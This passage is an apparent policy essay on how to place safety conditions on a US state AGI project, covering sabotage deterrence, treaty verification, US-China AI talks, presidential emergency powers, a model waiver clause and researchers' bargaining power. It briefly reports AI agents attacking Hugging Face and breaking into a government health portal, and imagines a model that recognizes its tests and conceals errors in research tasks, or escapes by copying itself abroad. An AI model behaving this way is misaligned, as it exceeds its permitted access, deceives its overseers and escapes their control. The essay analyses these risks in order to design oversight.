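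The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear states don't attack because each could destroy the other in return. An important weakness of the comparison is that a nuclear state can retaliate after an attack, while sabotage has to succeed before the rival finishes its AI. A state that is unsure how far its rival has got therefore has a reason to strike early.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, argued in 2025 that deterrence requires a red line that rivals can see someone approaching. The start of automated AI research is a poor red line because it could happen gradually, inside buildings that look the same as before. Sabotage might also only delay a project, which would then learn to hide and protect its next training run. Bombing a data center in a nuclear-armed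 country could start a war.

Defenders can reply that an uncertain threat can still make leaders cautious, and that the largest data centers are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city. This is a fair point about racing openly, but Schelling's argument still applies. The threat of sabotage lowers the value of racing for both sides, yet a government that stops needs to believe that its rival will stop too. Mutual sabotage is therefore a reason to negotiate assurances but a poor replacement for them.

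Wang, one of the paper's three writers, who became Meta's chief AI officer, now doubts that anyone could control a superintelligence. He wrote in November 2026 that it is "hard to imagine" people keeping control of one 1,000 times smarter than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If governments came to share his view, they would see less value in racing and would need less trust to hold back.

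### Two promises that failed

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for controlling atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, inspect for secret work and punish violations. No country could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. Soviet officials wanted everyone to ban and destroy atomic bombs first and agree on controls afterwards.

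Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed with no way to detect the Soviet bomb program, which was already under way. The American plan won a vote in the UN's atomic energy commission in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but failed in the Security Council. An AGI agreement could avoid this deadlock by dividing the concessions into small steps, so that neither side ever risked much by going first.

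Ukraine carried out its side of a security agreement first. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In Budapest in December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it, and Ukraine sent the last warheads to Russia in 1996. The agreement set no penalty for breaking these promises. Ukraine's main remedy was the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

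It is unclear whether Ukraine could have afforded to keep the nuclear weapons or learned to launch them, so giving them up may still have been reasonable. But a country that agreed to abandon its AI program in return for promises would be in much the same position. Storing its chips under joint seal would be safer than destroying them, because it could restart if the other side broke its word.

### Checking what a chip computes

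Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that an inspector in an AI data center would find no physical trace of what the chips had been doing. A chip used to train a forbidden model looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions. Inspectors could count the chips and measure their electricity use, which would show how heavily the chips were being used but not for what purpose.

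She describes several controls that manufacturers could build into chips. With offline licensing, a chip would stop working unless it periodically received a new license. A "fixed set" would let a chip connect only to a particular group of other chips, so that nobody could combine small clusters into one large enough for a major training run. More flexible devices would check each job against rules that several countries had agreed on and refuse the ones that broke them. Researchers think they could build convincing prototypes of these devices in about 18 months, but developing and installing hardware controls more widely could take several years.

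Existing chips can do a little of this. Some can produce a signed record of the software they are running, and Nvidia has built optional software that estimates where a chip is. Neither would be enough against a government that had the chips in its own building. In October 2025 academics used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD server processors, which allowed them to forge such signed records.

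Older chips without controls would become less of a problem over time. If the world's AI computing power tripled every year and all new chips had the controls, the old ones would provide only about a ninth of the total after two years.

Yonadav Shavit suggested another method in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a copy of part of the model they were training, and the developer would give inspectors a record of the whole training process. The inspectors could rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of the training and check the results against the saved copies. A developer who had secretly trained a different model would have trouble inventing a record that fit those copies. But the inspectors would have to handle parts of a confidential model, so both governments would need to trust the machines that did the checking.

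Hastings-Woodhouse would base her verification team, which could work with other countries, at an Energy Department laboratory. Sandia is a likely choice because it already develops ways to monitor treaties remotely. She would use the Defense Production Act to make Nvidia give the team's contract priority. The work should start before anyone wants a treaty, since an agreement reached in a crisis could not wait years for the technology.

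Rival states have developed verification methods together before. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate delayed approving it, partly because officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American scientists measured a nuclear explosion at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists measured one in Nevada. They compared readings from cables near the bomb with readings from seismic instruments farther away. The two governments then agreed on new verification rules, and the treaty took effect in 1990, 16 years after it was signed. The experiment is good evidence that rivals can let each other's experts into highly secret sites. It is weaker evidence that verification will be technically feasible for AI, because seismic measurement relies on ground shaking that travels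 thousands of kilometers, which computation does not produce.

Inspection has also helped once a treaty was in force. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by the middle of 1991. American inspectors lived next to a missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors next to one in Utah, to check what left the factories. Chip factories would suit the same kind of inspection because there are few of them. But inspection could not preserve such treaties once relations worsened. The United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. In 2023, Russia suspended its part in the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, and that treaty expired in February 2026.

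### The dialogue with China

The United States and China have begun talking about AI, but mostly about accidents. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to hold what the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The channel had no starting date. The announcement also did not explain which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026).

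A channel like this could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Australia said that one of them had also broken into a government health data portal. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese hospital, officials in Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, names a break-in by an autonomous agent as one likely reason to use the channel. He thinks both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they notify each other.

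Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He has also mentioned AI agents that nobody can control and the danger of terrorists or criminals using AI to obtain biological weapons, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported. These are sensible places to start because both governments want to avoid such disasters, whatever they think of each other. But they do not address the fear that one side will use superior AI against the other.

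Trump and Xi Jinping came closer to that subject in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese state news agency gave a less specific account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), saying that the two countries should keep AI "under human control". In *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Czech outlet Volny.cz asks whether a person would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. By 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans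 in charge of military AI* (2026).

The understanding is broader than the one Xi reached with President Joe Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it would do little to reassure a country that feared an American AGI, because Bessent's wording would still allow a president to approve an operation that an AI had planned from start to finish.

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in other countries. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. In the formula, the restrictions lower R, because having fewer chips makes China less likely to win a race. They may also lower q, if Chinese leaders take them as evidence of how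 the United States would treat China from a stronger position. It is hard to know which effect is larger. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

A state AGI project would make the incident channel more important and harder to operate. A law that requires companies to report accidents might not apply to a classified government laboratory, and the laboratory's leaders would be reluctant to tell Beijing that one of their models had escaped. The project's charter could list the incidents that officials must report through the channel, such as a model copying itself onto foreign computers, and set a deadline in hours.

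## Emergency powers that could override the conditions

A charter can require the project to keep its checkpoints even when a rival is pulling ahead, but a president who expected to lose the race might look for a way around them, and there are several in American law.

| Route | What the president relies on | What he has to do | Who can check him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver in the statute | A clause that lets him suspend the rule, usually for national security | Sign a finding and often send it to Congress | Almost nobody, since Congress gave him the choice |
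| Declared emergency | The National Emergencies Act of 1976 and the laws he activates under it | Publish a declaration, name those laws and renew it yearly | Congress, by passing a law he can veto |
| Compulsory orders | The Defense Production Act of 1950 | Find that the orders serve national defense | Courts, and Congress when the Act needs renewal |
| Commander-in-chief power | Article II of the Constitution | Give an order, which can be secret | Courts, if someone who knows about the order has the right to sue |
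| Secret legal opinion | The Justice Department's role as the executive branch's legal adviser | Ask its lawyers for a favorable reading | Officials who refuse to act on it, and anyone who leaks it |

A legal opinion usually supports one of the other routes. Officials who rely on such an opinion know that the department that wrote it is unlikely to prosecute them.

### Waivers and declared emergencies

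The easiest override is one that Congress writes into the law. The Jerusalem Embassy Act of 1995 held back part of the State Department's building budget unless the United States opened an embassy in Jerusalem by May 1999. The president could suspend the penalty for six months at a time to protect national security interests, and Clinton, Bush, Obama and Trump all did so over almost two decades. Congress knew about each suspension, but the president could renew it without a vote.

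People who expect a waiver may also stop preparing to comply. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, Congress told military suppliers to stop using certain Chinese materials. The RealClearDefense opinion piece *Congress Must Keep China Out of Our Defense Supply Chains* (2026) accuses the big contractors of delaying for years and then asking for waivers just before the deadline. An AGI project's leaders might likewise put off a safety case if they expect a waiver.

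The National Emergencies Act does not define an emergency. When the president declares one, he can activate any of well over 100 special powers in various statutes by naming them. Congress could originally end an emergency without his agreement, but since the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, it has had to pass a law, which the president can veto. In 2019 Trump declared an emergency to spend $3.6 billion of military construction money on the border wall. Both chambers voted to end it, he vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override him.

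A clause that allowed the safety conditions to be waived only "during a national emergency" would protect very little, because dozens of emergencies are normally in force and a president can invoke additional powers under an existing emergency by issuing a new order.

The Defense Production Act already contains a waiver like this. The president normally must notify Congress before making loans above $50 million under the Act, and he needs an act of Congress for purchases and similar support above that amount. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), he may skip the notice for loans in any declared emergency, or if he finds that a shortage would severely impair national defense.

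On 22 October 2026, Trump waived the requirements for purchases and similar support to expand oil production and refining, according to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026). *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act To Increase Petroleum Production* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump's memorandum cited the energy emergency he had declared 21 months earlier. The memorandum named no specific projects, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

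### The Defense Production Act and AI companies

*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes two compulsory powers in the Act. The government can move its orders to the front of a company's queue, which it does routinely. It can also force contracts on a company and allocate goods and services on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. The Act's power to requisition property expired in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, so the Act is a poor basis for the outright seizure of AI companies that Ackerman wants.

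President Biden used the Act's information-gathering part in 2023 to make AI developers report on their training and safety tests. Trump repealed that order in January 2025. Defense Secretary Hegseth's threat to Anthropic in February 2026 apparently concerned the compulsory part. The lawyer Joel Dodge says in AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) that no government had ever used the Act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe.

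Whether the threat was lawful depends on what Hegseth wanted. If he wanted the same model without the contract's limits, Rozenshtein thinks the government has a slightly stronger case, because the allocation power is broad. An order to retrain the model to remove its refusals would look more like a demand for a new product, which the Act does not clearly allow. The Supreme Court had just struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, and Rozenshtein expects courts to be skeptical when officials rely on ambiguous wording to claim vast powers.

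Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected that Hegseth was misusing the Act, Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). According to the legal website Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the threat by the end of the week and turned to excluding Anthropic from military contracts.

President Biden declared an emergency in August 2023 over China's progress in technologies that included AI, and used it to restrict American investment in Chinese companies. A later president could reuse this kind of declaration, though no president has publicly declared an emergency to take control of an American AI developer.

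The Defense Production Act could undermine safety conditions because it protects people who obey orders issued under it. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* quotes the provision, under which "no person shall be held liable for damages or penalties" for complying with an order. If Congress made it a crime to start a training run without the safety board's approval, a president could still order a company to start one, and its executives could claim this protection.

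Companies have already tried a similar argument. In April 2020, after health officials had closed meatpacking plants where Covid was spreading, Trump issued an order under the Act to keep plants open. When the families of workers who had died sued Tyson Foods, the company argued that it had been acting under federal officers. Two federal appeals courts rejected this claim, partly because the government had not ordered Tyson to do anything. A direct order to train a model would give a company a better argument.

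Opponents also could not rely on the Defense Production Act expiring. Congress extended most of it to 30 September 2026, but some sections, including the liability protection, are permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap bill moved the date to 11 December, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), and GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that Trump signed it in early September. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that the White House now wants another stopgap until 31 March, and that bill could extend the Act again. When the Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, during the Gulf War, the first President Bush used other laws to put military orders first. Contracts signed before a lapse continue.

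A House bill that passed its committee 41 to 0 in April would let presidents use the compulsory powers only in a declared emergency or disaster, and would end the waivers of notice for loans. The emergency requirement would restrain presidents less than it seems to, because they can easily declare an emergency. The version published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would limit a president's control of the civilian market for a material to one year, plus 180 days if he personally reported to Congress that the extension was essential. An AGI charter could also require a personal report to Congress, but it should exclude the Act and its liability protection by name as well.

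### Why an explicit ban is stronger than silence

A president might also act without any statute. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills because steelworkers were about to strike. Congress had considered giving presidents such a power five years earlier and decided against it. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the seizure was unlawful, and Truman gave the mills back.

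Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and wrote a separate opinion that courts still use. He divided presidential actions into three categories:

1. Congress has authorized the action. The president then has his own powers plus whatever Congress can give him, and courts rarely stop him.
2. Congress has not decided. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the outcome depends on circumstances.
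3. Congress has forbidden the action. The president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and he can win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress may not limit.

If a charter creates a safety board but does not mention war, the president's lawyers could argue that Congress never decided what should happen in wartime. They lose that argument if the charter states that no training run may start without the board's approval, "including in war or national emergency". A vague waiver would be worse than not mentioning war, because it would amount to authorizing the president to override the board.

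A ban can still fail in court. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court let the president ignore a law about how passports describe Jerusalem, because only the president may recognize foreign governments. A president could claim similar control over AI in wartime as commander in chief. That claim would be stronger for battlefield weapons than for a training run inside the United States, since the Court ruled in 1952 that the Korean War did not entitle Truman to seize steel mills.

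Truman's order was public, and the steel companies sued almost at once. The surveillance program that began in 2001 is a better guide to what might happen inside a secret project.

### The surveillance program that began in 2001

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, for officials to knowingly wiretap people without a special court's approval. It let the president wiretap without that approval for 15 days after a declaration of war, which gave Congress time to change the law if he needed longer.

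After the September 11 attacks, Congress authorized military force but did not declare war. On 4 October 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to intercept international messages to and from the United States without court orders when it suspected a link to terrorism. The NSA also collected records of Americans' calls and emails in bulk. Bush renewed his authorization roughly every 45 days. In October 2001, Congress also loosened the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 at the administration's request, but the administration did not ask Congress to authorize the NSA program. Alberto Gonzales, by then attorney general, said in 2005 that members of Congress had advised that amending the law to allow it would be "difficult, if not impossible."

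John Yoo, the only lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel who knew about the program, wrote its legal justification. He argued in November 2001 that the 1978 law could not restrict the president's power to gather intelligence in wartime. Five inspectors general reviewed the program in 2009 and found that Yoo had left out the 15-day clause and *Youngstown*. The NSA's own lawyers were not allowed to read his opinion, so almost nobody could point out the omissions.

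Jack Goldsmith became head of the Office of Legal Counsel, where Yoo had worked, in late 2003. He concluded that part of the program, mainly the bulk collection of internet records, had no adequate legal basis. The attorney general, John Ashcroft, was in the hospital, and his deputy, James Comey, refused to sign the next renewal. On the evening of 10 March 2004, Gonzales, then White House counsel, and the president's chief of staff went to Ashcroft's bedside to get his signature, but he also refused.

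Bush renewed the program the next day without the Justice Department's approval. Comey, FBI director Robert Mueller and other senior officials prepared to resign. Bush met Comey and Mueller on 12 March and agreed to changes, and the collection of internet records stopped later that month. It resumed in July, after the special court approved it on a different legal theory.

The public learned of the wiretapping on 16 December 2005, when the *New York Times* reported it after holding the story for about a year at the government's request. A federal judge ruled the program illegal in 2006, but an appeals court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs could not show that the NSA had listened to them. Nobody faced charges for running the program.

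In January 2007 the administration moved the wiretapping under the special court. Congress passed a temporary law that August and a longer-lasting one in July 2008, which created Section 702 and authorized much of what Bush had done in secret. The 2008 law also protected telephone companies from about 40 lawsuits over their help. But it restored some limits, such as yearly court review of the surveillance rules, and restated that the president could not bypass the statute.

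The threat of prison in the 1978 law deterred nobody at the top, partly because Yoo's opinion protected the people who carried out the orders. The requirement for a new signature every 45 days was more effective because it gave Comey a regular chance to refuse. An AGI charter should copy that requirement. It should also send every legal opinion about a condition to the safety board and the congressional committee, because Yoo's own colleagues rejected his arguments once they read them.

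Speed would be a larger problem for AI than it was for surveillance. The surveillance stayed secret for more than four years. In that time, a project with a new model due for review every eight weeks would go through about 27 models. If one of them escaped, Congress could not recover it by passing a law afterwards.

### Ways to harden a condition

| Measure | What it adds | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
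| No waiver | Makes any override a plain violation | A president who sees real danger may break it in secret |
| Short waiver with notice and automatic expiry | Brings the override into the open and ends it by default | The president renews it again and again |
| A vote of Congress to extend | Lets the override end if Congress does nothing | A frightened Congress votes yes |
| Personal liability | Gives engineers and executives a reason to refuse | Favorable legal opinions, pardons or later immunity |
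| Locks that need several key-holders | Work whatever the lawyers conclude | The president replaces key-holders, or engineers build around the lock |

Locks are the only measure here that doesn't depend on how officials read the law. For example, the project could encrypt a model's weights so that using them outside approved limits required three of five keys. If two key-holders were ill or unreachable, the other three could still unlock the weights. A president who wanted to use the model unlawfully would need to persuade or replace at least three people.

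Choosing the key-holders is difficult. Congress probably could not give the head of the Government Accountability Office a key, for the same reason it could not let him stop a training run. Board members could hold keys, but the president could dismiss them. The president would have a harder time collecting keys from contractors or allied governments, although allies might then block something Americans needed.

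### The case for some emergency power

Removing every waiver could be dangerous, though the history of surveillance makes it attractive. Suppose AI agents that had escaped from another country were attacking the electricity grid, and the best defense was a model still waiting for its safety review. A president would probably use the model whatever the law required, and many people would want him to.

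Some defenders of strict rules would accept that a president might break one in an emergency, and would make him answer for it afterwards. President Lincoln suspended the right to challenge detention in court in April 1861, while Congress was away, and defended his decision to Congress in July. Congress authorized such suspensions in 1863. But Lincoln acted in public, and a president who broke a rule inside a classified project would be under much less pressure to explain himself, so a narrow lawful exception is safer. The exception must also be usable. The 15-day exception in the surveillance law applies only after Congress declares war, which it has not done since 1942, so Bush could not use it in 2001.

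Mondaq's *The Compulsion Paradox And The Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* describes the Pentagon's democratic argument that Congress, the courts and the chain of command, not a supplier's contract, should hold the military to account. That argument is weaker against a board that Congress created, because the board would be part of the same system of accountability.

Emergency power to stop AI work needs fewer limits than power to continue it. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* reported that an export-control order on 12 June 2026 barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two strongest models, and that the company shut them off for all customers. Anthropic objected that the order gave no specific reasons and that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. It still accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair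 process set by law. A mistaken stop can cost a company a lot of money, but officials can reverse it the next day. The charter should let the president halt work immediately and require him to explain the decision afterwards.

### A model waiver clause

A clause that let work continue past a checkpoint might read:

1. The president may suspend one named checkpoint for one named model. He must personally find, in writing, that waiting would probably let a hostile state gain a decisive military advantage, or leave the country unable to stop a grave attack, within 60 days.
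2. He must give the finding, the intelligence behind it and every related legal opinion to the safety board and all members of the oversight committee. The suspension starts 72 hours later.
3. The suspension ends after 21 days unless Congress passes a law to extend it. The president may not suspend a checkpoint again over the same threat for a year.
4. Tests that the board has ordered continue during the suspension. The emergency halt, the isolation from outside networks, the logs and the bans on domestic surveillance and political use stay in force.
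5. When the suspension ends, the model and anything built with it stop work until the board approves them.
6. No declared emergency, order under another law or claim of constitutional power allows anyone to skip a checkpoint in any other way. Obeying such an order is not a defense to prosecution.

The third rule requires a law for an extension because Congress no longer has a legislative veto. Under the sixth rule, any other override would go against the will of Congress, which is where Justice Jackson considered presidential power weakest. The sixth rule also removes the protection in the Defense Production Act.

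### The clause in an invented crisis

Suppose the project has a model that could speed up the project's own research. The board has ordered a three-week test before anyone uses it, because the model seemed to recognize that earlier tests were tests. On the day the test starts, intelligence agencies report that a rival will have a similar model in use within five weeks. The director asks the president to suspend the testing requirement.

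The president signs the finding that day. The committee learns from the intelligence that the agencies put the chance at only 40 percent, based on one informant and the electricity use of one data center. The suspension starts on day 3, and the model begins work. The test would have ended on day 21, so the suspension saves the project at most 18 days.

On day 12, the agencies learn that the rival's data center was mostly serving customers, and they now expect the rival to need at least six months. The president does not withdraw his finding, because doing so would mean admitting a mistake. On day 21, the test shows that the model concealed errors in 9 of 600 research tasks. Congress does nothing, so on day 24 the model stops work and the board asks for repairs.

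Under an ordinary national security waiver, the model would have started on the first day with no end date, and nobody would have had to reconsider when the intelligence changed. Intelligence reports can be badly wrong. In the late 1950s many American officials feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs in 1961 showed that it had only a few.

The clause would work less well if the correction arrived on day 40. Congress authorized force three days after the September 11 attacks with a single dissenting vote, and it might extend a suspension almost as readily. Three weeks would at least give members time to hear from the board and see the test results. The model would also have spent those weeks inside the project, and engineers would have to find all the code it had written before they could be sure none of the concealed errors remained.

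## Bargaining power: when conditions can be won

A president would accept a clause like that only if he needed something from the people asking for it, such as money, skill or a model that a company already owned. Conditions are therefore easiest to win before a state AGI project starts, while it still depends on people who can refuse to help.

| Who | What they could withhold | Why their power fades once the project exists |
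|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Their skill | AI systems take over much of the research, and secrecy rules silence those who leave |
| Companies | Model weights, chips and cooperation | The government has its own copy of the weights and has hired the engineers |
| Congress | Money and legal authority | Refusing money now means abandoning billions already spent |
| Courts | Support for an order that someone challenges | Few outsiders know enough about a secret project to sue |
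| Allies | Chips, chipmaking machines and sites for data centers | The project has a stock of chips, though it will need newer ones |
| Voters | Their votes | The project is secret, and the next election may be two years away |

Companies seem to have the most bargaining power, since the government could hardly start the project without their models and engineers. But the government might be able to compel some of their cooperation under the Defense Production Act, and the Pentagon had other suppliers when Anthropic refused its terms. A company with enough bargaining power to set conditions might also use it to ask for profits and legal immunity instead of a safety board.

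### The same threat two years apart

Suppose a president needs 400 specialists for a new project, and 150 of them sign a pledge to join only if an independent board must approve each large training run. Without them, the project would start a year late. The board's reviews would delay it by about three months a year, so the president accepts the board.

Two years later the project has a strong model, and AI systems do most of its research. The 150 specialists are as skilled as before, but if they resigned now, the project would lose perhaps one month. Getting rid of the board would save three months a year, so the president would rather lose the specialists than keep the board.

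How easily the president can later remove or bypass the board depends on what the specialists won in the first year. If he created the board by executive order, he can abolish it with another. If the specialists held out until Congress had established the board by statute, he has to get Congress to repeal the statute, use a waiver, or break the law. People with temporary bargaining power should therefore use it to win a rule that will stay in force after that power is gone.

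### The scientists of 1945 and 1946

The scientists who built the atomic bomb tried twice within a year to change government policy, and their experience is the best precedent for researchers who want safety conditions on a state AGI project.

In June 1945, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on a desert or a barren island before using it on Japan. A panel of four leading physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, advised the government that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". In July Leo Szilard collected 70 signatures on a petition to President Truman and sent it through official channels. It reached the office of the secretary of war on 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima, and Truman almost certainly never saw it.

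Two months later the May-Johnson bill gave the scientists another chance. Andrew May, chairman of the House Military Affairs Committee, wanted to move quickly and held one day of hearings, but scientists' protests forced him to add a second. Groups from Chicago, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and New York sent members to Washington to explain atomic energy to senators and reporters. They formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists and, according to Forethought, supported Senator McMahon's rival bill. The next spring, Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed giving a military board broad power to review the new civilian commission's work. After many letters of protest, he settled for the weaker Military Liaison Committee.

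Timing explains much of the difference. By July 1945 the bomb was finished, so the government could use it even if its designers objected. That autumn the rules for atomic energy were still unsettled, and the laboratories were losing staff to universities. The scientists could also make their case in public by then. Before Hiroshima they could not legally reveal that the bomb existed, but afterwards newspapers were eager to print their opinions. The May-Johnson bill also needed a vote in Congress, so the scientists had hundreds of members they could try to persuade to vote against it, whereas the decision to use the bomb needed only the president.

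The scientists had help in 1945 that AI researchers might not get. Truman's advisers disliked the bill because it gave the president too little control over the commission. The war was over, so nobody could claim that a few months of debate would cost lives. Oppenheimer and Fermi at first supported the bill, but the campaign against it succeeded without them.

Once the government had a permanent weapons program, scientists found it harder to stop anything. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Three months later Truman ordered the work to continue. Hans Bethe, a leading theoretical physicist, at first refused to join but changed his mind after the Korean War began.

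### What AI company staff asked for in 2026

AI researchers organized on a similar scale in 2026. On 28 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to deliberately slow automated AI research.

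*More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* (Metz and Ghaffary) reports that the signatories came from nearly a dozen firms and included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence laboratory. By 2 August, the programmer Simon Willison had counted 1,324 names. They were a small fraction of the companies' staff, but a state project would want to recruit many of them.

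The letter is weaker evidence of bargaining power than its signatures suggest. The signatories did not threaten to withhold anything. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so his staff did not have to defy their employer to sign. The request was also modest. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it was for preparation, and that people could sign without believing that AI development should slow down yet. He considers this skillful drafting because it attracted people who disagreed about the danger. The White House accord two months later dealt with internal controls and audits but did not set the pace of development.

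The letter did show researchers how many of their colleagues were worried. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. An engineer who would refuse to join an unsafe project if 300 others also refused might not refuse alone. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported on an earlier letter about military AI, in which the employees accused the government of trying to divide the companies, which "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

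Forethought would like researchers to go further and form a coalition that sets limits on how governments may use their work and enforces them with boycotts. It suggests individual pledges because they would avoid the antitrust problems of an agreement between companies. A pledge about a state AGI project could be designed to take effect only once a set number of people had signed, so that nobody would risk their career for a boycott that never happened. It would need to name the condition exactly, because signatories to a vague pledge such as "I will join only if the project is safe" could be persuaded one by one that the condition had been met.

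### Pledges that companies can take back

Companies have also made safety promises, but they can rewrite them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle dangerous capabilities, once committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

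The new policy took effect on 24 February, while Anthropic was refusing to drop its contract limits for the Pentagon. The pause pledge carried a different risk, because a company that stops while others continue may fall behind the frontier and then lose its influence over how anyone builds AGI.

Anthropic may still pause. In November it postponed its next large training run, although no pledge required it to. But a pledge that a company can cancel when it becomes hard to keep is a poor substitute for a condition, and the director of a state project would be under at least as much pressure from a foreign rival. If companies want a safety board in exchange for their models, they should ask for a law that establishes it, since the project's leaders could revise a policy document as easily as Anthropic did.

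### What the polls asked

Polls suggest that most Americans would support conditions, although the questions were about AI in general. According to figures Wiblin cites, four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slows development. These figures match a spring 2025 Gallup survey in which people chose between keeping rules for "AI safety and data security", even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules.

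The wording makes the result less useful. Someone who mainly wanted companies to protect personal data would have chosen the first answer, which a weak law would satisfy just as well as a strong one. Neither answer mentioned China, which would dominate any argument about a state project. Wiblin also reports that 67 percent think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly, but he doesn't name the pollster.

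AI also decided few votes. Wiblin guesses it was the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the backlash against Republicans in November. An AP voter poll, reported in Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026), found that the cost of living and government corruption were among voters' top concerns, and that 70 percent wanted Congress to check the Trump administration. Advocates might therefore get further by presenting conditions as a limit on what any president could do with AGI than by explaining alignment.

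### The votes in the new Congress

The Congress that takes office in January 2027 will have large Democratic majorities. The final Senate result was 56 seats to 44 (CBS News, 2026). The Democratic total includes two senators who caucus with the party but do not belong to it (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). As of 3 December, after a recount in Minnesota, Democrats had 260 House seats to the Republicans' 173 (Commander, 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). Two Louisiana seats go to runoffs on 12 December (Yoon, 2026, *Democrats win 260th House seat with another upset victory*).

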